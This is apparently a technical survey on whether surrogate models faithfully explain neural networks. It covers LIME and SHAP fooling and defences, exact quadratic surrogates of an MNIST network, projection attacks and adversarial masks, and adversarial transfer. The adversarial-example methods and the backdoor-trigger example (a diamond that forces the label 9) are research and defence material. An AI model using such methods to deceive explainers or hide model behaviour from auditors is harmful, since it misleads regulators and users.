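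How much this matters depends on who is examining the model. A regulator has to consider that the company that built it may want to hide something, so a single reliable attack is a serious problem. A researcher studying their own model mostly needs to know how often the method fails by accident. The experiments with random noise come closer to measuring that, because nobody designed the noise to mislead, but they test how stable the maps are, and a stable map can still be wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues reject the conclusion that explanations are meaningless.

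### Defences

One defence is to use artificial inputs that look more like real data. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) describe three such methods, all of which weaken the attack on LIME and SHAP. Neighborhood SHAP fills in missing features from similar people, CLIME follows rules about which combinations of features are realistic, and EMaP moves inputs in ways that better preserve the shape of the data. They note that CLIME needs an expert to write the rules and only handles discrete data, and that it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP's explanations are as good as ordinary SHAP's. The trade-off is that a method that avoids unrealistic inputs cannot show which of the two thermometers a model uses.

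Carmichael and Scheirer's defence looks for signs of manipulation. For each artificial input, it compares the model's answer with the labels of the most similar real cases. If the answers look much more abnormal on artificial inputs than on real ones, the model may be treating the two differently. In their tests, the defence detected the attack by Slack and colleagues and recovered the features the attack had hidden.

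Another option is to combine methods, since a classifier built to fool LIME does not fool SHAP. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP scores together. The combined score resisted the existing attacks better than either method alone. But they did not build an attack against the combination, and they acknowledge this prevents a fair comparison. The underlying weakness remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, explains that a model that behaves unusually on unrealistic inputs can conceal its real behaviour from LIME and SHAP.

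A more ambitious defence changes how the surrogate is fitted. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, choose the surrogate $g$ that stays closest to the original $f$ under the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the two outputs. The set $\Delta$ limits how far each feature may move and how far all of them may move in total. Ordinary fitting leaves out the $\max$ and counts only the disagreement on unchanged inputs.

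This objective limits how differently the surrogate and the original can respond to a change. If the worst-case difference between their outputs is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then their responses to an allowed change in a single feature differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, because the outputs can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ before the change and up to $\varepsilon$ after it. The thermometer surrogate would fail badly. If $\Delta$ allows either reading to move by 3, any surrogate that ignores the first thermometer has an average worst-case error of at least 3, because the original's output can move by 3 in either direction while the surrogate's doesn't change.

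Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method, ROPE, on records of defendants released on bail in two US states. They fitted surrogates of a neural network to data from one state and measured their fidelity in both. They compared ROPE with methods including MUSE, which summarises a whole model as a set of rules.

| Surrogate | Fidelity in first state | Fidelity in second state | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
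| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19% |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 13% |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21% |
| ROPE, one linear formula | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6% |

The last column measures how much fidelity drops when the inputs change. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a version of this measure that alters each input with noise or an adversarial change instead of using a different population. In either version, a small drop does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. The single linear formula lost almost no fidelity, but it ended up no more faithful than MUSE because its fidelity was low from the start. ROPE with several rule sets did best in both states, and the results on school and health records were similar.

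These experiments tested natural differences between groups of people, not deliberate deception. The guarantee also covers only the changes in $\Delta$, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still respond wrongly to a larger change. Nor does the guarantee rule out fairwashing, since a company could search among surrogates with good worst-case agreement for one that makes its model look fair.

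## How is a fooling input built from a surrogate, and does it fool the original?

Lakkaraju and colleagues' defence is to start with a set of allowed changes and look for a surrogate that stays close to the original under all of them. Belrose and Rigg instead fitted surrogates to a digit classifier first, then used one of them to work out a change to the images that should ruin the classifier's answers, and ran the classifier on the changed images.

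Belrose and Rigg's classifier is the one-hidden-layer digit network $f(x)=\phi(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$ with ReLU units, trained on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images. They wanted to calculate the surrogates, one linear formula and one quadratic, from the network's weights, because a surrogate trained on data may pick up patterns from the data that aren't in the network. They still had to assume something about the inputs, because the best fit depends on which inputs the surrogate has to fit. If we know only the inputs' averages and covariances (how strongly each pair of pixels varies together), assuming that the inputs are Gaussian adds the least to what we know.

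### The best linear fit

Write the linear surrogate as $g(x)=x\beta+\alpha$, where $\beta$ is a table with a row for each of the 784 pixels and a column for each of the ten digits. Ordinary least squares gives the values that make the average squared gap between $f$ and $g$ as small as possible:

$$\beta=\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x,f(x)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}[x]\,\beta .$$

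The second factor of $\beta$ measures how each pixel varies with each score. The first factor corrects for correlations between pixels, so that a pixel's slope doesn't include its neighbour's effect on the score. In the two-thermometer example, a surrogate fitted to both readings has a slope of 1 on the thermometer wired to the heating and 0 on the other.

Normally someone would estimate $\mathrm{Cov}[x,f(x)]$ by running the network on many inputs. With Gaussian inputs, there is an exact answer. The input to hidden unit $i$ is a weighted sum of pixels, $y_i=x\cdot w_i+b_i$, so it is Gaussian too. A result called Stein's lemma then gives

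$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(y_i),x_j\big)=\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\phi'(y_i)].$$

For ReLU, the slope $\phi'$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the probability $p_i$ that the unit is on. In other words, the ReLU weakens the unit's link with every pixel by the same factor. If we put this into the formula for $\beta$, the covariance of the pixels cancels and leaves

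$$\beta=W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(p_1,p_2,\dots)\,W_2 .$$

The best linear fit is the product of the network's two weight matrices, with each hidden unit's contribution multiplied by the fraction of inputs for which the unit is on. A unit whose input has mean −1 and standard deviation 1 is on for 16% of inputs, so its contribution is multiplied by 0.16.

Computing the constant $\alpha$ requires the average output of each hidden unit, which depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the unit's input. Exact formulas like these avoid a lot of sampling. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance of the output for this kind of network and compares them with estimates from random inputs. The error in the estimated mean shrank only about 32-fold when the number of samples grew a thousandfold.

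A single Gaussian describes digits poorly, because images of 0 and images of 1 cluster in different places. Belrose and Rigg therefore used a Gaussian mixture, with one Gaussian per digit, matched to the mean and covariance of that digit's real images. The total covariance is then the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance of the class averages, and every piece still has an exact formula. The cancellation above no longer works, because a hidden unit may be on for most 3s and few 7s. They chose MNIST partly because the mixture suits it well. According to earlier work they cite, people find it hard to tell the mixture's samples from real digits.

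### Adding squares and products

A quadratic formula adds the square of each pixel and the product of each pair of pixels to a linear formula, so it can express that two pixels matter only in combination, which a linear formula cannot. Fitting it is still a linear least-squares problem, because the quadratic formula in $x$ is a linear formula in a longer list $z$ that contains the pixels and all their squares and products.

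The new ingredient is the average of $\phi(y)\,x_kx_l$, where $y$ is the input to a hidden unit and $x_k$ and $x_l$ are two pixels. To calculate it, split each pixel into a part that follows $y$ and a remainder:

$$x_k=a_k+c_k\,y+\varepsilon_k .$$

With Gaussian variables the remainder $\varepsilon_k$ is independent of $y$, so multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)x_kx_l]={}&c_kc_l\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)y^2]+(a_kc_l+a_lc_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)y]\\&+\big(a_ka_l+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_l)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)].\end{aligned}$$

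(The last bracket appears in the paper as a product instead of a sum, which seems to be a misprint.) Every average on the right involves only the number $y$, so an integral over hundreds of pixels has become three integrals over one bell curve. The same method works for cubes and higher powers.

On MNIST, the covariance table of $z$ was too large to fit on the graphics card used. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 squares and products, so the table has about 95 billion entries and takes up roughly 380 gigabytes. The time to solve the equations also grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels. The equations are trivial to solve if the pixels are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian, because every entry off the table's diagonal is then zero.

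So Belrose and Rigg calculated the quadratic coefficients for that easy case, then refined them by gradient descent on samples from the Gaussian mixture, adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error. A least-squares error has no false low points where gradient descent could get stuck, so the result should be close to the true best fit. But the quadratic surrogate for MNIST, unlike the linear one, is therefore partly a trained model.

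At the end of training, the quadratic formula explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They measured this, like their other figures for explained variance, on samples of the mixture and not on real digits. They also fitted both formulas at many points during training. The share of variance that the linear formula left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic formula's unexplained share hardly changed. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use pairs of pixels. The patterns in the coefficients looked most like digits between roughly 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network began to overfit.

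### One ReLU unit

A single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input is small enough to work through by hand. We can write it as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}x+\tfrac{1}{2}|x| .$$

The first half is already linear. The best linear fit keeps it and replaces $\tfrac12|x|$ with its average, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}=0.399$. The best quadratic fit replaces $\tfrac12|x|$ with a parabola, and the numbers come out as

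$$g_1(x)=0.399+0.5x,\qquad g_2(x)=0.199+0.5x+0.199x^2 .$$

These are the first terms of an infinite series that *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives in full. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ is ½, so the variance of the output is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}=0.341$. The linear term contributes 0.25 to this variance, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.73. The quadratic term adds 0.080 and raises $R^2$ to 0.97.

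*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) lists ReLU's first coefficients. The third is zero and the fourth is negative, so a cubic term would add nothing and the next improvement comes at degree four.

| | $R^2$ | Output at $x=-2$ | Output at $x=-6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit | 0.73 | −0.60 | −2.6 |
| Quadratic fit | 0.97 | 0.00 | 4.4 |
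| Degree-four fit | 0.99 | 0.08 | −13.6 |

At −6 the fits rank in the reverse order, and the one with the highest $R^2$ has the largest error. A standard Gaussian produces a value that low about once in a billion draws, so these errors have almost no effect on the score. The quadratic fit is worse than the linear one for all inputs more than about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, or roughly one input in 60,000. The surrogate with the lower fidelity is therefore better for predicting how the unit responds to an extreme input.

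Raising the degree further brings diminishing returns. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) proves that the coefficients of ReLU's series shrink slowly, so the unexplained share falls only about as fast as $d^{-3/2}$, where $d$ is the degree. At degree six, the explained share for this unit is 0.992.

### From the coefficients to a change in the images

To find out which changes to an image should matter most, Belrose and Rigg used a singular value decomposition of $\beta$. It rewrites the linear surrogate as

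$$g(x)=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,r_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of 784 pixel values, and $x\cdot u_i$ measures how much of that pattern the image contains. Each $r_i$ is a pattern of ten scores, for instance "more 3, less 8". $\sigma_i$ is how far the scores move when the image moves one unit along $u_i$, and the pairs are ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. There are only ten pairs because $\beta$ has ten columns. The image patterns are at right angles to each other, so we can remove one from an image without changing how much of the others it contains.

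The attack removes the first $k$ patterns from every image:

$$x'=x-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, 3 and 1, and a surrogate uses only their sum. The surrogate's pattern then gives equal weight to both pixels. Removing the pattern subtracts 2 from each pixel, leaving 1 and −1. The sum is now zero, as it would be for any image treated this way, but the difference between the pixels is still 2, so the output of a network that used only the difference would not change.

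With all ten patterns removed, the linear surrogate returns the constant $\alpha$ for every image and so always picks the same digit. Its accuracy must therefore drop to about 10%, the level of guessing. The network's accuracy need not drop, because the network still receives whatever the image contained in the other 774 directions and might be able to recognise digits from those.

The network's accuracy on test images fell almost exactly in step with that of the linear and quadratic surrogates as $k$ increased. It was below 50% after four patterns and near chance after all ten. The digits are still easy to read in the altered images shown, though Belrose and Rigg did not test this with human readers.

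The quadratic surrogate declined even though the patterns came from the linear one. This suggests that its square and product terms didn't carry enough information in the remaining directions to recognise digits.

This attack differs from the one Szegedy and colleagues introduced, which searched separately for each image for an almost invisible change that would make the network's error as large as possible. Belrose and Rigg apply one rule to every image and construct it without consulting the network. They also don't limit the size of the change, because the rule removes however much of the ten patterns an image contains. Many of the altered images may therefore not meet the usual definition of an adversarial example. The lack of a search is an advantage for testing a surrogate, because a search against the network can find an input that fools it whether or not the surrogate is any good.

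### How hard a test it was

The altered images differ from anything in the mixture used for fitting, so they test the surrogates out of distribution. But removing a pattern can only reduce an image's overall size (the square root of its summed squared pixel values), so the attack stays far from the extreme inputs where the quadratic formula for a ReLU unit becomes inaccurate. A test that added large amounts of a pattern might have given a different result.

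Accuracy is also a fairly coarse measure because it averages over images. Two classifiers could both fall to 45% while making their mistakes on different digits. For each altered image, the surrogate gives ten scores, which predict the digit the network should now choose. A match on those individual choices would be stronger evidence than a match between two accuracy curves.

They also don't report a baseline with random directions, which would remove ten random patterns from each image and measure the accuracy again. On average, ten random directions out of 784 contain 1.3% of an image's squared size, so the network would probably have stayed accurate. Results from other attacks support this. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested 2,000 random changes to each image, each five times as large as a known adversarial one. Typically, fewer than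 5% of images were misclassified after any of these changes.

That makes it unlikely that ten arbitrary directions would have done the same damage. But ten directions chosen in another sensible way might have, such as those along which digit images vary most, or those from a linear classifier trained independently of this network. The strength of the attack as evidence depends largely on how it compares with attacks that use those directions.

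An earlier paper, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), did include such a contrast. It also applied one projection to every image, but kept the chosen directions and removed the rest. It chose directions by how sharply the original network's output curves along them, and compared the most curved with the flattest. The most curved directions were largely responsible for the network's classifications, and the paper argues that a network should be vulnerable along precisely the directions it relies on. The attack on MNIST depends on the same link between reliance and vulnerability, but takes its directions from a surrogate.

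### Networks that are quadratic to begin with

The quadratic surrogate has a predecessor in which there is nothing to approximate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks whose hidden layer has no ReLU or similar function. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Leaving out constants, the score for a digit is then exactly

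$$s(x)=x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

The table $Q$ lists the effect of each pair of inputs and is computed directly from the weights. The right-hand side is its eigendecomposition. Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern, $(v_i\cdot x)^2$ measures how strongly the input matches it, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is how much that match counts for or against the digit.

The smallest example is a score equal to the product of two pixels, which we can rewrite as

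$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The pattern "both pixels bright" counts in favour, and the pattern "one brighter than the other" counts against. The rewriting removes the interaction between the pixels, so we can consider each pattern separately.

In the MNIST network, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two most important patterns in favour respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The patterns that count against a 5 were less intuitive, but one responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a flat stroke. When the researchers retrained networks of the same size from scratch, the leading patterns had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024),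 an earlier version of the work, found that keeping ten patterns per digit and deleting the rest lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Each match is squared, so the sign of a pattern has no meaning. An image can score highly by matching either the pattern's bright parts or its dark parts, but matching both cancels out. Some patterns are therefore harder to interpret than they look, because one eigenvector can represent 1s that slope in two different directions.

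Pearce and colleagues also tried a case with a known answer. The AI researcher Stephen Casper had challenged people to work out the rule a network used to label digit images. The network labels an image "true" if it resembles a secret target image or its negative. Pearce and colleagues' method cannot handle Casper's own network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. Its table had one large positive eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector was a picture of the target, a particular handwritten 1. They found the target from the weights alone, whereas people who had solved the original puzzle needed several methods and access to the data.

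### Masks made from the weights

Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks from these patterns. A mask is a fixed pattern of brightness that they add to every image to push the network towards one chosen digit, such as 3.

The obvious mask would be the leading eigenvector for 3 itself. The trouble is that patterns for different digits overlap, so adding one of them also raises the match with others. The mask $m_i$ should raise the match with $v_i$ and leave the match with every other pattern $v_j$ in the chosen set unchanged:

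$$v_i\cdot m_i=1,\qquad v_j\cdot m_i=0\quad\text{for } j\neq i .$$

A matrix called the pseudoinverse provides the smallest masks with this property. Pearce and colleagues calculated it for a set of ten leading positive eigenvectors. Suppose there are two patterns, $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$. The mask for the first is $(1,-1.33)$. Its match with the first pattern is 1, and its match with the second is $0.8-0.8=0$. The mask's larger value is at the second pixel, where the first pattern is zero, and it is there only to cancel the overlap between the two patterns. Similarly, with digits, the eigenvector looks like a 3, but the mask made from it does not.

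If we add $c$ times the mask to an image, the term for $v_i$ goes from $\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$ to $\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x+c)^2$. For example, if the original match $v_i\cdot x$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 1, the term goes from $0.04\lambda_i$ to $1.44\lambda_i$. A small mask can shrink the term if the match is negative. With a match of −0.5 and a $c$ of 0.5, the term drops to zero. Once $c$ is more than twice the size of the original match, the term rises whether the match was positive or negative.

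Pearce and colleagues found that masks built from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy, on average, much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled at random. The masks also made the network classify inputs as 3 more often, as predicted. This is a more specific success than in the experiment on the ReLU network, where accuracy fell to chance.

The shuffled mask is a useful control because it has the same brightness values as the unshuffled mask, and therefore the same size, but lacks the arrangement that should matter. However, it is a lenient control for this network, because Pearce and colleagues trained the network with random noise added to its images. The network had learned to tolerate noise, and a shuffled mask looks a lot like noise.

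A second experiment avoids this objection. It used a network trained without noise, whose eigenvectors put weight on a few pixels at the edge of the image, a sign that the network had learned chance patterns in the training set. The mask changed only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, where nobody would look to identify a digit. This mask also hurt the network's performance more than its random baseline did, so the strange weights in the eigenvectors reflected a real weakness of the network.

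For testing surrogates, these experiments are mainly useful as a comparison. The attack on the ReLU network works only if the formula resembles the network closely enough and Belrose and Rigg drew the right conclusion from it. In a bilinear network, the formula is exactly equivalent to the network, so a failed mask could only have meant that someone had misjudged the formula, perhaps by ignoring too many small eigenvalues.

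The method works only on networks built this way from the start, which rules out most networks that people already use. Small bilinear language models needed only about 6% more training data than models with a standard layer to reach the same quality, and no more computing time.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy further by using a hidden layer that is only roughly quadratic. On images of clothing, the resulting network was 86.2% accurate, against 84.6% for a bilinear network, and its most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 with the bilinear ones. But the eigenvectors no longer describe the network exactly, so there is again a gap between the explanation and the network. Abohwo and Mosen judged the eigenvectors by appearance and similarity but did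 not build masks from them, so it is unknown whether they predict what fools the network.

### More layers and harder images

The exact formulas of Belrose and Rigg cover one hidden layer. They require each hidden unit's input to be Gaussian. A second hidden layer would receive the outputs of the first layer's ReLU units, which are not Gaussian because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* has the same problem and suggests treating each layer's input as Gaussian anyway, but the results would be approximations of unknown quality.

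Formulas of higher degree are impractical because of their size. For a network with $m$ hidden units and $k$ inputs, calculating a formula of degree $n$ involves a table with $mk^n$ entries. With 100 hidden units and 784 pixels, that is 61 million entries for a quadratic and 48 billion for a cubic. Belrose and Rigg conclude that two is the highest practical degree for large networks, and that their approach is of little use where the best quadratic fit is poor. They propose trying it on the MLP layers of language models but have not done so. They also concede that the Gaussian assumption will not suit every kind of data, and in those cases they recommend starting from their formula and training it further on real samples.

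A deeper bilinear network can still be written as an exact formula, but the formula grows quickly. A stack of $L$ layers gives a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$, so three layers can reach degree eight (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*). Splitting every layer into eigenvectors produces a tree whose branches multiply with each layer. Dooms and colleagues looked for a simpler structure in a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs. They found that about 90% of what its first two layers compute, measured by the size of the weights, was linear. This let them trace the last layer's patterns back to the image, where they looked like digits.

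*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares two deep polynomial networks without writing out their formulas. It works through the layers one at a time to compute the average product of the networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs. Scaling this average gives a similarity score that equals 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

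To test the score, they trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparisons on ordinary images missed the change because none of those images had a diamond. The new score detected it and traced it to the digit 9. A score slightly below 1 is harder to interpret, since it is an average over Gaussian inputs and can hide large errors on rare ones, just as the $R^2$ of 0.97 did for the single ReLU unit. The method also works only on networks made of polynomial layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any practical measure of this kind exists for ordinary networks, so checking the surrogate's predictions on chosen inputs remains necessary for them.

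The most serious limit on the projection attack may be that Belrose and Rigg tested it only on MNIST. Linear models can solve MNIST, according to Dooms and colleagues, so it is not very surprising that ten linear directions contain most of what a network uses to tell the digits apart. On the photographed house numbers, a linear model is right only 23% of the time, while a ReLU network with one hidden layer reaches 85.7%. A linear surrogate of that network would have to leave out most of what makes it accurate. Removing the surrogate's ten directions might then do little harm, or it might do harm for reasons the surrogate does not capture.

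## If the original is fooled too, what has been shown?

When Belrose and Rigg removed the surrogate's patterns from the digit images, the network failed along with the surrogate. How much this shows depends on what else could have made the network fail. In the simplest case, an attack on the surrogate is mathematically certain to work on the original.

### When the attack must work

Let $m_f(x)$ be the original's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Let $m_g(x)$ be the surrogate's margin, and suppose the two margins differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in some region. Then for any altered input $x'$ in that region,

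$$m_g(x')<-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_f(x')\le m_g(x')+\varepsilon<0 .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, an image that gives the surrogate a margin of −0.5 must also fool the original, whose margin is at most −0.2. An image that gives the surrogate a margin of −0.2 might not, because the original's margin could be as high as 0.1.

For an exact copy, $\varepsilon$ is zero and every attack transfers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to query a network and build a copy that is exact except for rounding errors. Attacks built on the copies fooled the originals 100% of the time.

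Unless the surrogate is a copy of the original, the guarantee depends on the region of inputs it covers. The quadratic fit to a single ReLU unit stays within 0.2 of the unit's output for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5, but if we extend the region to −6, $\varepsilon$ must be 4.4. For a real network, $\varepsilon$ is also hard to find, because it is the largest gap between the two models' outputs anywhere in the region, and a sample of inputs may miss that gap.

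### What an average error guarantees

Fidelity scores measure an average gap, which guarantees much less. Suppose the mean squared gap between the two margins is $\delta$ on ordinary data. Every input with a gap above $t$ adds more than $t^2$ to the total, so there cannot be many of them:

$$P\big(|m_f(x)-m_g(x)|>t\big)\le\frac{\delta}{t^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.04$, the mean squared gap in the two-thermometer example, at most 4% of ordinary inputs have a gap above 1.

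Altered inputs are more common in the test than in the data, though. If no kind of input is more than $C$ times as common in the test as in the data, the mean squared gap in the test is at most $C\delta$, and the bound becomes $C\delta/t^2$. At $C=25$ the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

In practice $C$ can be far larger than 25. The projection attack removes each pattern completely, and an image drawn from the Gaussian mixture has zero probability of lacking a pattern completely, so no finite $C$ covers that attack. The quadratic surrogate's explained variance of over 95% therefore guaranteed nothing about the altered images.

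Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, prove a bound for explanations taken from a surrogate. They study graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as the users of a Bitcoin trading platform. They distil the original $\Phi$ into a linear surrogate $\Psi$ and use $\Psi$ to give each nearby point an importance score. They count an explanation as faithful if weighting the points by these scores barely changes the prediction, even after small amounts of noise. If $G$ is the graph and $t(G)$ is the weighted graph, then

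$$\|\Phi(G)-\Phi(t(G))\|\le\|\Phi(G)-\Psi(G)\|+\|\Psi(G)-\Psi(t(G))\|+\|\Psi(t(G))-\Phi(t(G))\|.$$

The middle term is the explanation's error on the surrogate. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than $\alpha$, the other two terms add at most $2\alpha$.

The proof requires $\alpha$ to hold for the weighted and noisy graphs too, but the surrogate was trained only on the original's outputs for the unaltered graph. Pereira and colleagues also don't report $\alpha$, only how often the two models predicted the same class, which was 86.6% to 99.9% of the time for their main type of network. The outputs are lists of probabilities, which can be at most 1.41 apart, so the bound rules nothing out if $\alpha$ is 0.71 or more. The theorem correctly links distillation error to faithfulness, but the experiments don't show that the error is small where the theorem requires it to be.

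### Fooling models that nobody copied

Without a guarantee, a successful attack is only evidence. The main objection to that evidence is that adversarial examples often transfer between models that were never fitted to each other. Papernot and colleagues used this in 2016 and 2017 to attack networks they could not inspect.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse. To test this, they slightly altered photographs from a standard ten-class set until a network misclassified each one, then relabelled each with the class the network had chosen. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but new networks trained only on these photographs still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared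 with 10% for guessing. When they gave all photographs from the same class the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, the new networks still classified 43.7% correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on the photographs with fixed wrong labels. The types that learned the most from these photographs were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples from the first network. This suggests that attacks transfer because different networks pick up the same fragile patterns from the data.

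A surrogate could find those patterns too, without capturing anything specific to the original. Its attack would still show that the original responds to the pattern. But if any competent model trained on the same data would have led to the same attack, the attack's success is no reason to trust the surrogate's other explanations of the original.

More recent experiments support the objection. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a student distilled from two networks produced attacks that fooled a third network about 95% of the time, although the student had never been trained to imitate that one. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks built on some of these networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. The experiment allowed larger changes to the inputs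 than usual, which makes transfer easier.

But transfer is not always this strong. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated photographs of faces, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 fake images to fool each network, then tested the altered images on all the others. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, an average of 7.2% of the fakes that a network had previously caught passed as real after being altered. With CW-EOT, which looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise, the figure was 19.5%.

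They also compared pairs of networks that had a property in common with otherwise similar pairs that did not.

| Property in common | Increase in transfer, AutoAttack (percentage points) | Increase in transfer, CW-EOT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

There is no standard transfer rate that a surrogate has to beat. The rate depends on the attack and on what the models have in common, so researchers have to measure it with the same attack and a closely matched network.

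Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a network more resistant, also affects how well attacks transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer between most classifiers but stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained networks also work on a wider range of targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to conflict with these findings, since it found no link between a network's robustness and how well attacks built on it transfer. However, it compared only networks that already had some defence. Each correlation also used only ten networks, and the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so the study could easily have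 missed a moderate link.

### How much a success is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of the evidence. To update the odds that the surrogate captures this particular network, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the surrogate captures this network})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{a rival explanation is true})}.$$

In an invented example, attacks from a surrogate that captures the network would succeed on 80% of images. One rival explanation for a success is that any change of this size does damage. If random changes of the same size succeed on 4% of images, the ratio of the success rates is 20, and against this rival a single success raises the probability that the surrogate captures the network from 50% to 95%. Another rival explanation is that the surrogate reflects only the shared training data. If attacks from a surrogate of a different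 network succeed on 64% of images, the ratio is 1.25, and a single success raises the probability from 50% to only 56%.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, measured both kinds of rate for a different purpose, detecting stolen networks. They searched for adversarial examples that fool a network and its distilled copies but not independently trained networks.

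| Examples | Success on copies | Success on independent networks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, very small changes | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Their method, larger changes | 98% | 75% | 1.3 |
| An older method | 17.6% | 16.3% | 1.1 |

Larger changes succeeded more often but were weaker evidence, because they also fooled more of the independent networks. These ratios may overstate the evidence, since Lukas and colleagues selected examples for how well they distinguished the two groups. They also built the examples on the original and tried them on the copies. A surrogate test does the reverse, and transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other.

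Testing many images can turn a weak ratio into strong evidence. With 100 examples, Lukas and colleagues perfectly separated copies from independent networks. In the invented case, if the attack works on 80 of 100 images and the rates of 80% and 64% are exact, the combined ratio is about 440.

However, the 64% would be an average over many possible networks. If attacks from surrogates of other networks succeed anywhere between 50% and 85% of the time, then 80% is unremarkable, no matter how many images we test. So we also need several comparison networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a formula that can be used here:

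$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of comparisons that score at least as high}}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of comparisons. If we fit surrogates to 20 other networks and none of their attacks fools the original as often, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. This is a fair test only if the other networks were trained in the same way as the original.

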